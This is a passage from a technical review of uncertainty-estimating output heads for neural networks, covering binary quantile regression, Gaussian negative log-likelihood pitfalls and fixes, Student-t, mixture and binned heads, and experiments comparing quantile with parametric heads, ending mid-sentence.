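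Assuming linearity adds some information, because the signs at many inputs locate the boundary where the linear function is zero, which fixes the ratios between its coefficients. When the inputs take only a limited number of values, the signs may not fix these ratios. According to *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming* (2025), the data then generally narrow the coefficients down to a range. *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) points out that the maximum score estimator also discards some information. If p equals exactly 1 − τ at some input, the linear function must be zero there, but the estimator doesn't use this equation.

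With an unrestricted neural network, however, one can multiply the hidden score by a different positive number at each input without changing any label. Suppose the courier promises 2 km orders within 6.7 minutes, so that 70% of them are late, the same share as at 10 km. The 90% quantile of lateness is 3.9 minutes at 2 km and 19.4 minutes at 10 km, but the labels have the same distribution at both distances, so no method can recover this difference from the labels alone.

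The labels determine a single point of each delivery-time distribution. For 10 km orders, that point is the 30% quantile, 33.6 minutes. A second threshold would add another point. If the records also showed which orders took more than 53 minutes, the three classes would have probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, and the 90% quantile would be 53 minutes. Ordered classes therefore contain information about an underlying number when the boundaries between them are known.

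Volgushev uses quantiles of the hidden score to estimate p, which is easier to interpret than coefficients of unknown scale. The estimate is the share of levels at which the fitted quantile is at least zero. Each level has its own linear function, so the spread of the score can vary with the inputs. The method converges as fast as smoothing over a single input, however many inputs there are, but this requires the quantile to be linear for levels near 1 − p.

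Volgushev also shows that estimates at different levels become independent in large samples, correcting Kordas, who had concluded that they remain correlated. The estimate at level τ depends mainly on examples where p is close to 1 − τ, and these differ for each level. In ordinary quantile regression, where the target itself is observed, the same examples are used to estimate every level.

### Binary quantile regression with a neural network

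Tambwekar, Maiya and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Applications of Quantiles in Deep Binary Classification*, apply the hidden-score idea to neural networks. Their network uses the fixed-grid design, with an output f_τ(x) for each level. The label is 1 if f_τ(x) + ε is at least zero, where ε follows the asymmetric Laplace distribution that corresponds to the pinball loss. This assumption gives the probability of a 1:

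m_τ(f) = 1 − τ exp(−(1 − τ)f) if f > 0, and (1 − τ) exp(τf) if f ≤ 0.

The loss for each level is the cross-entropy of this probability,

−y ln m_τ(f) − (1 − y) ln(1 − m_τ(f)),

added up over levels, with a penalty for quantile crossing. Unlike the maximum score objective, it has a usable gradient. The loss is Lipschitz with constant max(τ, 1 − τ), the same as for the ordinary pinball loss.

From the outputs, Tambwekar and colleagues compute a confidence score δ. It is the smallest distance d from the median level for which

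f_{0.5−d}(x) ≤ 0 ≤ f_{0.5+d}(x).

If the quantiles change sign close to the median, δ is near 0 and the classification is doubtful. If nearly all of them have the same sign, δ is near 0.5.

They prove that an example with score δ has a misclassification rate of 0.5 − δ. Suppose the hidden score's median is positive, so the network predicts class 1. Half of the hidden score's probability lies below the median, including a share δ between zero and the median. The remaining 0.5 − δ lies below zero, where the label is 0 and the prediction is wrong.

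The proof assumes the quantiles are correct, so the researchers also measured the error rates. The tested values of δ are multiples of 0.1. If the score is rounded up to the next multiple, cases listed under 0.1 have true values between 0 and 0.1, so their error rate should be around 0.45.

| δ | Expected error rate | Heart disease | Film reviews | Cancer survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
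| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The agreement is good for heart disease, but the score is overconfident for most of the cancer cases. A user can reject doubtful cases by requiring a high δ. With a threshold of 0.5, the network would classify 91% of the film reviews but only 26% of the cancer cases.

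### Do the outputs match the hidden quantiles?

Tambwekar and colleagues checked the quantiles themselves on data in which the hidden score was known. They simulated six datasets and turned nine regression datasets into classification tasks by thresholding the target. They trained the network with the labels but not the scores. The table shows the share of true scores below each predicted quantile for some of these tasks.

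| Data | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated sine curve | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Concrete strength above 35 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| House price above $180,000 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Wine quality above 6 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Yacht resistance above 7.5 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

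Coverage is close to the stated level near the median and less accurate farther from it, but these figures come from rescaled values. Tambwekar and colleagues standardized the true scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then subtracted the mean of the network's median outputs from all its quantiles and divided the results by the standard deviation of those median outputs. They rescaled only to make the comparison possible, since labels don't determine the scale. A user who has only labels can't convert the outputs into units such as minutes or dollars.

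Average coverage can also look reasonable when the individual quantiles are wrong. Suppose the hidden score is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the rest. If the network fits the label probabilities perfectly, its rescaled 90% quantile covers 96% of scores overall, which is within the range of the published results. But it covers 100% of scores in the first group and 92% in the second. In the first group, the predicted quantile is almost 10 standard deviations above the mean, when it should be 1.3 above.

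In all six simulated datasets, the noise had the same distribution at every input. If one also knows the shape of that distribution, p determines the centre of the hidden score, apart from its units. The simulations do not include cases like the courier's, where the spread of the hidden score changes with the distance.

### Every output is a function of p

The published loss itself shows what an unrestricted network learns. For a given input, the expected loss at level τ is

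−p ln m − (1 − p) ln(1 − m),

where m is the modelled probability m_τ(f). Its derivative with respect to m is zero only at m = p. Because m_τ(f) always increases with f, exactly one output gives m = p:

f_τ = ln(τ/(1 − p))/(1 − τ) if p > 1 − τ, and ln(p/(1 − τ))/τ otherwise.

This formula depends on the input only through p, so each output expresses the same probability on a different scale, as the following values show.

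| p | f at τ = 0.1 | f at τ = 0.5 | f at τ = 0.9 | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −5.88 | 0.00 | 5.88 | 0.00 |
| 0.70 | −2.51 | 1.02 | 10.99 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.00 | 3.22 | 21.97 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 2.56 | 7.82 | 45.00 | 0.49 |

The output changes sign at τ = 1 − p, so δ is |p − 0.5|. A classifier that predicts the more likely class is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), which equals 0.5 − δ, so the theorem about the error rate is correct but familiar. An ordinary classifier with accurate probabilities gives the same confidence score with a single output. Tambwekar and colleagues compare δ with Trustscore, a measure of how close an input is to trustworthy examples, but an ordinary classifier's probability would be a more informative comparison.

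The distance between the outputs doesn't measure data uncertainty either. The outputs for levels 0.1 and 0.9 are 11.8 apart when p = 0.5 and 42.4 apart when p = 0.99, so the interval widens as the label becomes more certain.

Tambwekar and colleagues also suggest passing the quantiles through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, to get a prediction interval for the class probability. For p = 0.7, this gives an 80% interval from 0.07 to almost 1.00. The interval would be just as wide if the network had been trained on unlimited data and estimated p exactly, so its width doesn't measure how uncertain the estimate of p is.

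### What can differ with limited data

The derivation assumes enough data and a network flexible enough to fit p at every input. In practice, the shape of the loss affects which errors a network makes first, how fast it memorises its training labels, and how a penalty on its weights changes the result. The crossing penalty and the shared layers may also regularise the network.

Tambwekar and colleagues tested this by flipping some of the training labels at random and measuring accuracy on the whole dataset against the correct labels. The table shows the results for three of the eight datasets.

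| Dataset | Loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Cross-entropy | 0.919 | 0.822 | 0.645 |
| | Binary quantile | 0.899 | 0.836 | 0.700 |
| Titanic survival | Cross-entropy | 0.874 | 0.858 | 0.756 |
| | Binary quantile | 0.872 | 0.859 | 0.805 |
| Sonar | Cross-entropy | 0.957 | 0.786 | 0.586 |
| | Binary quantile | 0.946 | 0.801 | 0.607 |

With correct labels, cross-entropy did slightly better on seven datasets and tied on the eighth. With 30% or 40% of labels flipped, the binary quantile loss did better on all eight. Tambwekar and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of quantiles, though they note that such noise levels are extremely high.

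With unlimited data, both losses would lead to the same decisions despite the flipped labels. Flipping a share r of the labels changes p to r + (1 − 2r)p, which stays on the same side of one half as long as r is below one half. The advantage must therefore come from how the networks behave with limited data, most likely because the binary quantile loss makes them slower to memorise wrong labels.

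The quantile level also matters when the model can't produce an arbitrary p at each input. *Bayesian Quantile Regression for Misclassified Binary Data* (Song, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same asymmetric Laplace assumption with a linear function, which has this limitation. Choosing the level amounts to choosing the curve that turns a score into a probability, so it affects the fitted probabilities as well as the coefficients.

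Song and colleagues studied survey responses from 20,115 married women in Indian cities, 17% of whom reported spousal violence in the previous year. Some women conceal such violence, so the model includes the probabilities of a false "no" and a false "yes", with prior information about both. A false "no" was more likely than a false "yes" at every level. When the model ignored misreporting, women with jobs appeared more likely to report violence. When it accounted for misreporting, the evidence for this link was weak, particularly at lower quantiles, but greater household wealth was still linked to fewer reports.

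Such a model can be useful, and one can compare levels by how well they fit the labels. But interpreting the coefficients as effects on particular quantiles of a hidden tendency depends on the assumed noise and the linear form. Song and colleagues also have to fix the noise scale in advance.

### Lesion detection

*Deep Quantile Regression for Uncertainty Estimation in Unsupervised and Supervised Lesion Detection* (Akrami, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) applied label quantiles to medical images on which experts disagree. Four radiologists had marked suspicious nodules in lung scans, and the network estimated how likely an expert was to mark each pixel.

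They gave a U-Net, a standard network for labelling pixels, four output heads at the levels 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Each head maximised Kordas's smoothed objective with a sigmoid σ in place of the step. The expected value for one pixel is

[p − (1 − τ)] σ(f),

which is highest when σ(f) is as close as possible to 1 for p above 1 − τ, and to 0 for p below it. Each head should therefore learn to mark the pixels whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold. One can do the same with an ordinary U-Net by applying four thresholds to its predicted probability.

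Akrami and colleagues made this comparison on 1,992 test images. The table shows the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between two areas from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

| Area marked by | Quantile U-Net and experts | Ordinary U-Net and experts | Quantile and ordinary U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 4 experts | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| At least 2 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| At least 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
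| All 4 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The quantile loss brought no significant improvement, as the derivation would predict. But the two networks often marked different pixels, especially where all four experts agreed, so at least one network had not reached the theoretical optimum. In 64% of the test images, there was no pixel that all four experts had marked, so the networks had few examples of full agreement to learn from.

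In the same paper, quantiles worked better when the target was a number. A network trained on brain scans with few lesions learned to reconstruct normal tissue, and pixels whose brightness fell far outside the predicted range counted as lesions. When the network predicted a mean and a variance, the variance was much too small and the AUC was 0.52. When it predicted two quantiles, from which Akrami and colleagues calculated the mean and variance, the AUC was 0.92. The Dice coefficient rose from 0.006 to 0.37, and to 0.41 after a conformal correction.

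### QuantProb

Challa, Saha and Dhavala (2023), in *QuantProb*, use label quantiles to compute new probabilities for a classifier that someone has already trained. They want its calibration to hold up when images become blurred or noisy. For two classes, the method works as follows:

1. Take the classifier's probability f(xᵢ) for each training example.
2. For each of several levels τ, create a new label that is 1 if f(xᵢ) > 1 − τ and 0 otherwise.
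3. Train a second network, which takes τ as an extra input, to predict these labels.
4. For a new input, output the share of levels at which the second network predicts 1.

If the second network reproduces the new labels perfectly, the procedure returns the original probability. For example, if f(x) = 0.7, the label is 1 at every level above 0.3, so it is 1 at 70% of the levels. Challa and colleagues prove a version of this for a classifier whose probabilities are already correct. Any change in the probabilities must therefore come from how the second network generalises or from a modification they make in practice.

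That modification replaces the threshold 1 − τ with a quantile of the classifier's logits on the training data, weighted to balance the classes. A perfect second network would then return the rank of an image's logit among these weighted logits. An image whose logit exceeds 80% of them would get a probability of 0.8, regardless of what share of such images belong to the class.

Challa and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. This error grew with severity for the ordinary classifier. With QuantProb it stayed roughly constant but was not zero, as we would expect if the outputs are close to ranks.

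They then applied Platt scaling, which corrects the probabilities by fitting a curve to held-out labels. This removed the error on clean images, but the error again increased with corruption. Challa and colleagues prefer a slightly higher constant error to a small one that grows, although they acknowledge that they would not prefer a very high one. They also show that no method can keep the error constant under every change, because reversing all the labels would make a perfectly calibrated classifier badly wrong.

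With more than two classes, QuantProb treats each class as a separate yes-or-no problem, so its probabilities need not add up to 1.

*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) also works with ranks, so the "quantile" in its title is not a quantile of the label. It replaces each confidence with its rank among the confidences on a calibration set. A confidence of 0.98 has rank 0.4 if 40% of the calibration images have a confidence of 0.98 or lower. This leaves the expected calibration error unchanged but spreads the examples evenly along the scale, so a dense cluster of similar confidences no longer dominates it.

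## Output heads that assume a distribution

A parametric head describes the target's whole distribution with a few numbers. If the distribution has the assumed shape, a parametric head needs less data than learning each quantile separately. If it doesn't, the predicted quantiles stay wrong however much data there is. The Gaussian head, the most common version, can also fail during training in a way that quantile heads avoid.

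### The Gaussian head and its gradient

For each input, a Gaussian head outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², usually with a softplus function to keep the variance positive. David Nix and Andreas Weigend proposed this design in 1994. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the density that the predicted distribution assigns to the observed target. Leaving out a constant, it is

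L = ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

A larger variance reduces the second term but increases the first. For a fixed mean, the best variance is the average squared error. The derivatives are

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y)/σ², and ∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²)/(2σ⁴).

Half the squared error, (y − μ)²/2, has the derivative μ − y with respect to the predicted mean μ. The Gaussian loss divides this derivative by the predicted variance, which changes how much each example influences training. Suppose a network predicts most delivery times to within about 1 minute but misses by about 10 minutes in one district, whose one-way streets it hasn't learned yet. If its predicted standard deviations match these errors, the gradient for the mean has size 1/1² = 1 for a typical delivery and 10/10² = 0.1 for one in that district. Under squared error, the sizes would be 1 and 10. The Gaussian loss therefore gives the least influence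 to the predictions that most need correcting, and the imbalance grows as the other predictions improve.

Dividing by the variance makes sense when the errors are noise, because a delivery subject to large random delays gives little information about the mean. But early in training, the network can't distinguish noise from a pattern it hasn't learned yet.

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) demonstrates the problem on a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise of 0.01. The network first learned roughly the best straight line, with a variance that matched the large errors around it. It then began to fit the curve at one end, where the variance shrank and the examples came to dominate the gradient. Dividing by σ² has the same effect on the mean as drawing examples with probability proportional to 1/σ². For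 each example in the poorly fitted region, this effective probability fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The network still hadn't learned part of the curve after ten million updates, whereas training with squared error found the best fit in 100,000. The true mean and variance still minimise the expected loss, so the failure comes from how gradient descent approaches the minimum.

### Repairs

The remedy that Seitzer and colleagues propose, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β) and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes

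(μ − y)/σ^(2−2β).

With β = 0 this is the original loss, and with β = 1 the mean has the same gradient as under squared error. With β = 0.5, the error is divided by the standard deviation, so both gradients in the delivery example equal 1. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with this value. They tested the losses on predicting how an object will move in two tasks, one with a sliding object and one with a robot arm. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), multiplied by 1,000, and the log-likelihood, for which higher is better.

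| Loss | Sliding: RMSE | Sliding: log-likelihood | Arm: RMSE | Arm: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian NLL | 19.2 | 8.0 | 1.63 | 18.7 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 0.96 | 24.7 |
| Squared error | 6.8 | – | 1.03 | – |
| Student-t | 15.5 | 11.3 | 1.17 | 30.4 |

On the sliding task, the network trained with Gaussian NLL had almost three times the error of the one trained with squared error. It assigned high uncertainty to a fraction of the examples and learned little from them, and these were the ones that captured the physical interactions.

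A later method, "faithful" training, gives the mean exactly the gradient of squared error and prevents the variance output from influencing the shared layers. But those layers may then discard information that is useful only for predicting the variance. For example, if distance determines the average delivery time and the hour determines only the spread of delivery times, nothing in the training makes the shared layers keep the hour.

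Another option is to predict the Gaussian's natural parameters, η₁ = μ/σ² and η₂ = −1/(2σ²), as *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) does. The derivative of the NLL is μ − y with respect to η₁ and μ² + σ² − y² with respect to η₂, so neither involves dividing by the variance.

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, train a network to predict only the mean, freeze it, and then use held-out data to fit a linear variance output to each of its layers. The prediction is an equal mixture of the resulting normal distributions, which all have the same mean. On one molecular property, fitting the variance outputs on 200 held-out examples was enough to beat networks that had learned the mean and variance together.

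### How serious is the problem?

Jordahn and colleagues generally didn't see the failure that motivated these repairs. For the internal energy of small molecules, the ordinary Gaussian network had a mean absolute error of 6.00, compared with 5.59 for a network trained with a constant variance. For Californian house prices, the Gaussian network had the lower error, 0.291 compared with 0.308. They suspect that earlier researchers stopped training when the validation NLL was lowest, before the mean had converged.

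That can't explain the sine curve, where ten million updates weren't enough. But the sine curve is an extreme case because its noise is tiny compared with the errors of the first straight-line fit, and larger networks and higher learning rates did somewhat better on it. The failure is real, but how much it matters depends on the data and the training settings. Learning the spread can even improve the predicted mean. *Halo* (2026) reports better point forecasts of time series from networks that learn both a location and a scale, as expected when the differences in spread are mostly noise.

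Jordahn and colleagues found overfitting of the variance to be the bigger problem. A large network can fit its training targets almost exactly. The squared errors then approach zero, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the variance approaches 1/(2σ²). This is always positive, so each update reduces the variance, which makes the derivative larger still. The predicted variances were often still in the right order across inputs, and multiplying them all by one constant, chosen on held-out data, restored a reasonable scale. Without that step, the test likelihoods were extremely poor.

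Quantile heads that overfit also produce intervals that are too narrow, but they avoid the first problem because a wide predicted interval doesn't shrink the gradient of the pinball loss for the median.

### Student-t distributions and mixtures

A Student-t head outputs a location μ, a scale s and often the degrees of freedom ν, which control how heavy the tails are. With ν = 3, about 1.5% of outcomes lie more than five scale units from the centre. For a normal distribution, fewer than one in a million lie more than five standard deviations away. The size of the gradient for the location is

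(ν + 1)|y − μ| / (νs² + (y − μ)²).

With ν = 3 and s = 1, the gradient of the Student-t loss with respect to the predicted center is 1.0 for an error of 1 and only 0.39 for an error of 10, so outliers have little influence. A Gaussian head with σ = 1 would have a gradient of 10 for the larger error. In the tests by Seitzer and colleagues, the Student-t head had the best likelihoods in the table but larger errors than β-NLL. Its distribution is symmetric, so it can't represent the courier's skewed delays.

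A mixture head combines several simple distributions. With K normal components, it outputs K means, K variances and K weights that sum to 1, and the density is the weighted sum of the component densities. With enough components, a mixture can approximate almost any shape, including skewed ones. Dubey and colleagues list mixtures and Student-t distributions as the options when errors are not normally distributed. Quantiles of a mixture have no simple formula, but software can search for the value at which the cumulative distribution function reaches τ.

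### Binned heads

A binned head turns regression into classification by dividing the target's range into bins and outputting a probability for each. The density within a bin is the bin's probability divided by its width. Adding up the probabilities from the lowest bin gives the cumulative distribution function, which can be inverted to get any quantile. The quantiles can't cross because no probability is negative.

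The binned output head in TabPFN comes from *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021), which chose the bin edges so that each bin was equally likely in the synthetic training data. For targets without fixed limits, the paper replaced the outermost bins with halves of a normal distribution to provide tails. It also proves that a binned head can approximate any sufficiently regular density on a bounded range as closely as desired. Binned heads are therefore about as flexible as quantile heads, although they train on a likelihood.

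Newer models use the same design. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reads quantiles off the bins, and the company's *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), with 220 million parameters, still predicts probabilities for fixed bins. Mitra-v2, a pretrained model for tables from AutoGluon, replaced its predecessor's single-number output with 1,000 bins.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for bins, ignores how far the predicted bins are from the correct one. Suppose a delivery takes 40.5 minutes and the bins are one minute wide. One forecast gives the correct bin a probability of 1% and the bin below it 90%. Another gives the correct bin 1% and the bin from 10 to 11 minutes 90%. Both have a loss of −ln 0.01 = 4.6, but the first would have a much lower CRPS. *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression* (Rudenko, Bulgakov and colleagues, 2026) describes variants that spread each training target over neighbouring bins with a bell-shaped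 weight, so that probability placed near the correct bin is penalised less than probability placed far from it.

### What the right assumption saves

Suppose n orders have identical inputs and normally distributed delivery times. A quantile head has to locate the 95% quantile directly, which has the variance τ(1 − τ)/(nf²). A Gaussian head can instead estimate the mean and standard deviation from all n orders and compute μ + zσ, where z is 1.645 for the 95% quantile. In large samples, the estimated mean has variance σ²/n, the estimated standard deviation has variance σ²/(2n), and the two are independent. The variance of the estimated quantile is therefore

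(σ²/n)(1 + z²/2).

The table gives both variances in units of σ²/n.

| Level | Direct estimate | Gaussian estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.57 | 1.00 | 1.6 |
| 0.90 | 2.92 | 1.82 | 1.6 |
| 0.95 | 4.47 | 2.35 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 13.94 | 3.71 | 3.8 |

At the 95% level, the direct estimate needs about 1.9 times as many orders as the Gaussian estimate to be equally precise, and at 99% it needs about 3.8 times as many. The Gaussian estimate has the largest advantage in the tail because it uses the spread of common outcomes to locate rare ones. These ratios are only a rough guide for a network.

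### What the wrong assumption costs

The courier's delay in minutes over 1 km follows an exponential distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both 1. With unlimited data, a Gaussian head learns both numbers correctly and outputs the 90% interval [−0.64, 2.64]. The total coverage of 92.9% looks slightly cautious, but every miss is on the upper side, as it was for the normal distribution fitted to the 10 km deliveries. The error also changes with the stated probability:

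| Stated probability | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual coverage | 89.8% | 92.9% | 94.8% | 97.2% |

A developer who checked only the 95% interval would find almost perfect coverage, but outcomes fall outside the 99% interval nearly three times as often as they should.

A conformal correction can fix the interval's total coverage but not the shape of the assumed distribution. Scaling the 90% interval until it covers 90% of outcomes gives [−0.30, 2.30], and all the misses are still above it.

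With little data, assuming the wrong distribution can still give a more accurate estimate than estimating the quantile directly. The Gaussian estimate of the 95% quantile converges to 2.64 instead of the true 3.00, but its variance is only 9.7/n, compared with 19/n for the direct estimate. The direct estimate has the lower mean squared error only from about 75 observations. A head that assumed an exponential distribution would do better than both, with a variance of 9.0/n and a bias that vanishes as n grows. A designer who knows the shape of the noise therefore has good reason to use a parametric head, even if that shape isn't normal.

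### A target with two peaks

Suppose a drawbridge lies on the courier's route. If it is down, the delivery takes about 20 minutes, and if it is up, about 40. Both cases are equally likely, and times vary around each value with a standard deviation of 1 minute.

A Gaussian head learns a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 10. Its density is highest at 30 minutes, when almost no deliveries arrive, and its 90% interval runs from 13.5 to 46.5 minutes. The true 5% and 95% quantiles give a shorter interval, from 18.7 to 41.3 minutes, but most of that interval also contains almost no deliveries. A mixture or binned head can output two separate ranges, from 18.4 to 21.6 and from 38.4 to 41.6 minutes, which together contain 90% of deliveries and have a total width of only 6.6 minutes.

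A quantile head can represent the same two ranges if it predicts enough levels. The first range runs from the 0.025 quantile to the 0.475 quantile, and the second from the 0.525 quantile to the 0.975 quantile, with a jump of 17 minutes between them. The user has to look for this jump, because the levels on either side of it depend on how often the bridge is up. It can't be detected from the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles alone.

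The median is also unstable here. Almost any prediction between the peaks has nearly the same pinball loss, and a small change in the share of orders delayed by the bridge can move the best prediction from one peak to the other.

### Densities, tails and several targets

The heads differ in what a user can obtain from them:

| Head | Density | Skewed or two-peaked targets | Tails | Several targets together |
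|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Formula | No | Normal | Yes, with covariances |
| Student-t | Formula | No | Heavy | Yes, with a scale matrix |
| Mixture | Formula | Yes | Set by its components | Yes |
| Bins | Probability divided by width | Yes | Added at the edges | One at a time in current models |
| Quantiles | From gaps between quantiles | Yes, with enough levels | Added beyond the last level | One at a time |

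A density gives the likelihood needed to combine a prediction with other evidence using Bayes' rule. In *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts* (2026), TabPFN's bins gave densities directly, whereas the densities derived from 199 TabICL quantiles can contain artificial bumps.

Binned and quantile heads both need an assumed tail beyond their range, but the rest of the distribution can stay free. For a heavy-tailed target, *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2021) extrapolates from a quantile that the data determine well, such as the 90% quantile:

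Q(1 − p) ≈ Q(0.9) × (0.1/p)^γ,

where the data also provide an estimate of γ, the heaviness of the tail. For the target that exceeds y with probability 1/y², which TabICLv2's exponential tail fitted badly, γ is 0.5 and the 90% quantile is 3.16. The formula then gives the correct 99.99% quantile, 3.16 × 1,000^0.5 = 100. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) uses a related family, the generalised Pareto distribution, and shows that this reduces the variance of the estimated high quantiles.

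Parametric heads have a clearer advantage when there are several targets. Suppose a trip has a 5% chance of being late and a 5% chance of going over its fuel budget. The chance of both is 0.25% if they are independent, but about 2.5% if time and fuel are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. A Gaussian head can output this correlation along with the two means and variances. Separate quantiles or bins for each target can't distinguish the independent case from the correlated one.

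When a model predicts the targets one after another, the results depend on the order and can also be inconsistent with its direct prediction of a single target. Klötergens and colleagues used TabPFN to predict a wine's quality without giving it the wine's colour. They then averaged its predictions for red and white wine, weighted by the probability it assigned to each colour. The two distributions should have been equal but differed clearly. Every model they tested was inconsistent in this way on every dataset.

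### Why Toto 2.0 changed its output head

The first version of the forecasting model Toto used a mixture of Student-t distributions. For Toto 2.0, Khwaja and colleagues replaced it with nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9. The mixture had worked well at the original size, but with larger models and more varied data it became numerically unstable when the network's internal values were large. It also diverged when predictions approached zero, which the researchers attribute to the variance term in its normalisation.

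A small predicted scale s can make the Student-t gradient very large. For ν = 3, the gradient can reach about 1.15/s, so a scale of 0.001 allows gradients above 1,000. The pinball gradient never exceeds 1, whatever the network predicts. The cross-entropy gradient for each raw bin score also stays between −1 and 1, which may help explain why binned heads work in large models too.

Besides the new head, Toto 2.0 has a new optimiser, a new way of scaling its inputs, more synthetic training data and a method for forecasting many steps at once, so its better forecasts can't be credited to the quantiles alone. The new head's outermost quantiles are at 0.1 and 0.9, so the widest interval it predicts directly is an 80% interval, whereas the old mixture defined a density and therefore every quantile, including those far out in the tails.

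## Experiments that compare quantile and parametric heads

Few comparisons isolate the effect of the output head by changing only the head and its loss while keeping the rest of the network, the training data and the tuning the same. In those that come closest, quantile heads were better calibrated than Gaussian heads but no better calibrated than more flexible parametric heads. Benchmarks of complete models give mixed results because the models also differ in size, architecture and training data.

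### SQR and a Gaussian head on eight datasets

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz made an early comparison in the paper that introduced SQR. They built 95% prediction intervals for eight standard datasets with SQR, a Gaussian head and four other methods, using 20 random seeds. They kept only the models whose intervals covered between 92.5% and 97.5% of the validation examples, then averaged those models' test coverage and interval width. The ± figures are standard deviations.

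| Dataset | Gaussian coverage (%) | SQR coverage (%) | Gaussian width | SQR width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 94 | 92 | 0.55 ± 0.20 | 0.36 ± 0.09 |
| Concrete | 94 | 94 | 0.32 ± 0.09 | 0.31 ± 0.06 |
| Energy | 94 | 94 | 0.12 ± 0.18 | 0.08 ± 0.03 |
| Kin8nm | 93 | 93 | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.23 ± 0.02 |
| Naval | 96 | 95 | 0.15 ± 0.25 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |
| Power | 94 | 93 | 0.18 ± 0.00 | 0.18 ± 0.01 |
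| Wine | 94 | 93 | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 0.45 ± 0.04 |
| Yacht | 93 | 93 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.06 ± 0.04 |

SQR's intervals were narrower on five datasets, equally wide on one and wider on two. Only SQR and the Gaussian head had models that passed the coverage filter on every dataset. Dropout had passing models on four datasets and gradient-boosted decision trees on three.

A conference reviewer of Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz's paper objected that SQR offered no real improvement, because its results were usually within one standard deviation of those from the much simpler Gaussian head. The reviewer suspected that the noise in these datasets was too simple to need a flexible distribution. They also asked for a comparison with a mixture of normal distributions, but the published table doesn't include one.

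A standard deviation describes how much single runs vary, and an average over many runs varies less. If each average covers about 20 independent runs, SQR leads on Boston and Wine by three to four standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The Gaussian head's lead is about as clear on Yacht and clearer on Kin8nm. The differences on Concrete, Energy and Naval are at most about one standard error. Each head therefore has a convincing lead on two datasets, which supports the reviewer's conclusion that SQR had no consistent advantage.

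SQR's intervals on Boston were 35% narrower, and its lower coverage explains little of that difference. For a normal distribution, reducing coverage from 94% to 92% makes an interval 7% narrower.

On Energy and Naval, the standard deviation of the Gaussian head's interval widths is larger than their average. Since a width can't be negative, a few runs must have produced very wide intervals. The training problems of the Gaussian loss may have caused this. SQR's widths varied much less on both datasets.

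The table also can't show how often each head produces a well-calibrated model, because the coverage filter removes most models with poor coverage before the comparison. Chung and colleagues, who didn't discard such models, found SQR badly calibrated on several of these eight datasets.

### Four heads on the same forecasters

Adler and colleagues ran the cleanest test so far. They took five pretrained forecasting models, all of which came with quantile heads, and froze everything except the head. They passed a large, varied collection of time series through each model, stored the features that reached the head, and trained four new heads on those features:

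- a quantile head,
- a Gaussian head,
- a Student-t head, and
- a mixture of a normal, a Student-t, a log-normal and a Laplace distribution.

The new quantile head served as a control. It forecast as well as the original one, so retraining had not harmed the models. The evaluation then covered all 20 combinations of model and head on six datasets not used to train the heads.

The quantile, Student-t and mixture heads had very similar calibration errors on every dataset. The Gaussian head usually had larger errors and was consistently underconfident. The choice of head hardly affected the accuracy of the median forecast, although the Gaussian head was sometimes slightly less accurate.

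Adler and colleagues also tested a mixture of five normal distributions and a mixture of five Student-t distributions. Both were about as well calibrated as the other flexible heads. Like the Gaussian head, the normal mixture uses normal distributions and can be trained on a likelihood. The Gaussian head's problem therefore seems to be the shape of a single normal distribution, as Adler and colleagues suspected.

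Heavy tails can produce this pattern. Suppose forecast errors follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Rare large errors make up much of its variance, and a Gaussian head learns that variance correctly. Its intervals then have the following coverage:

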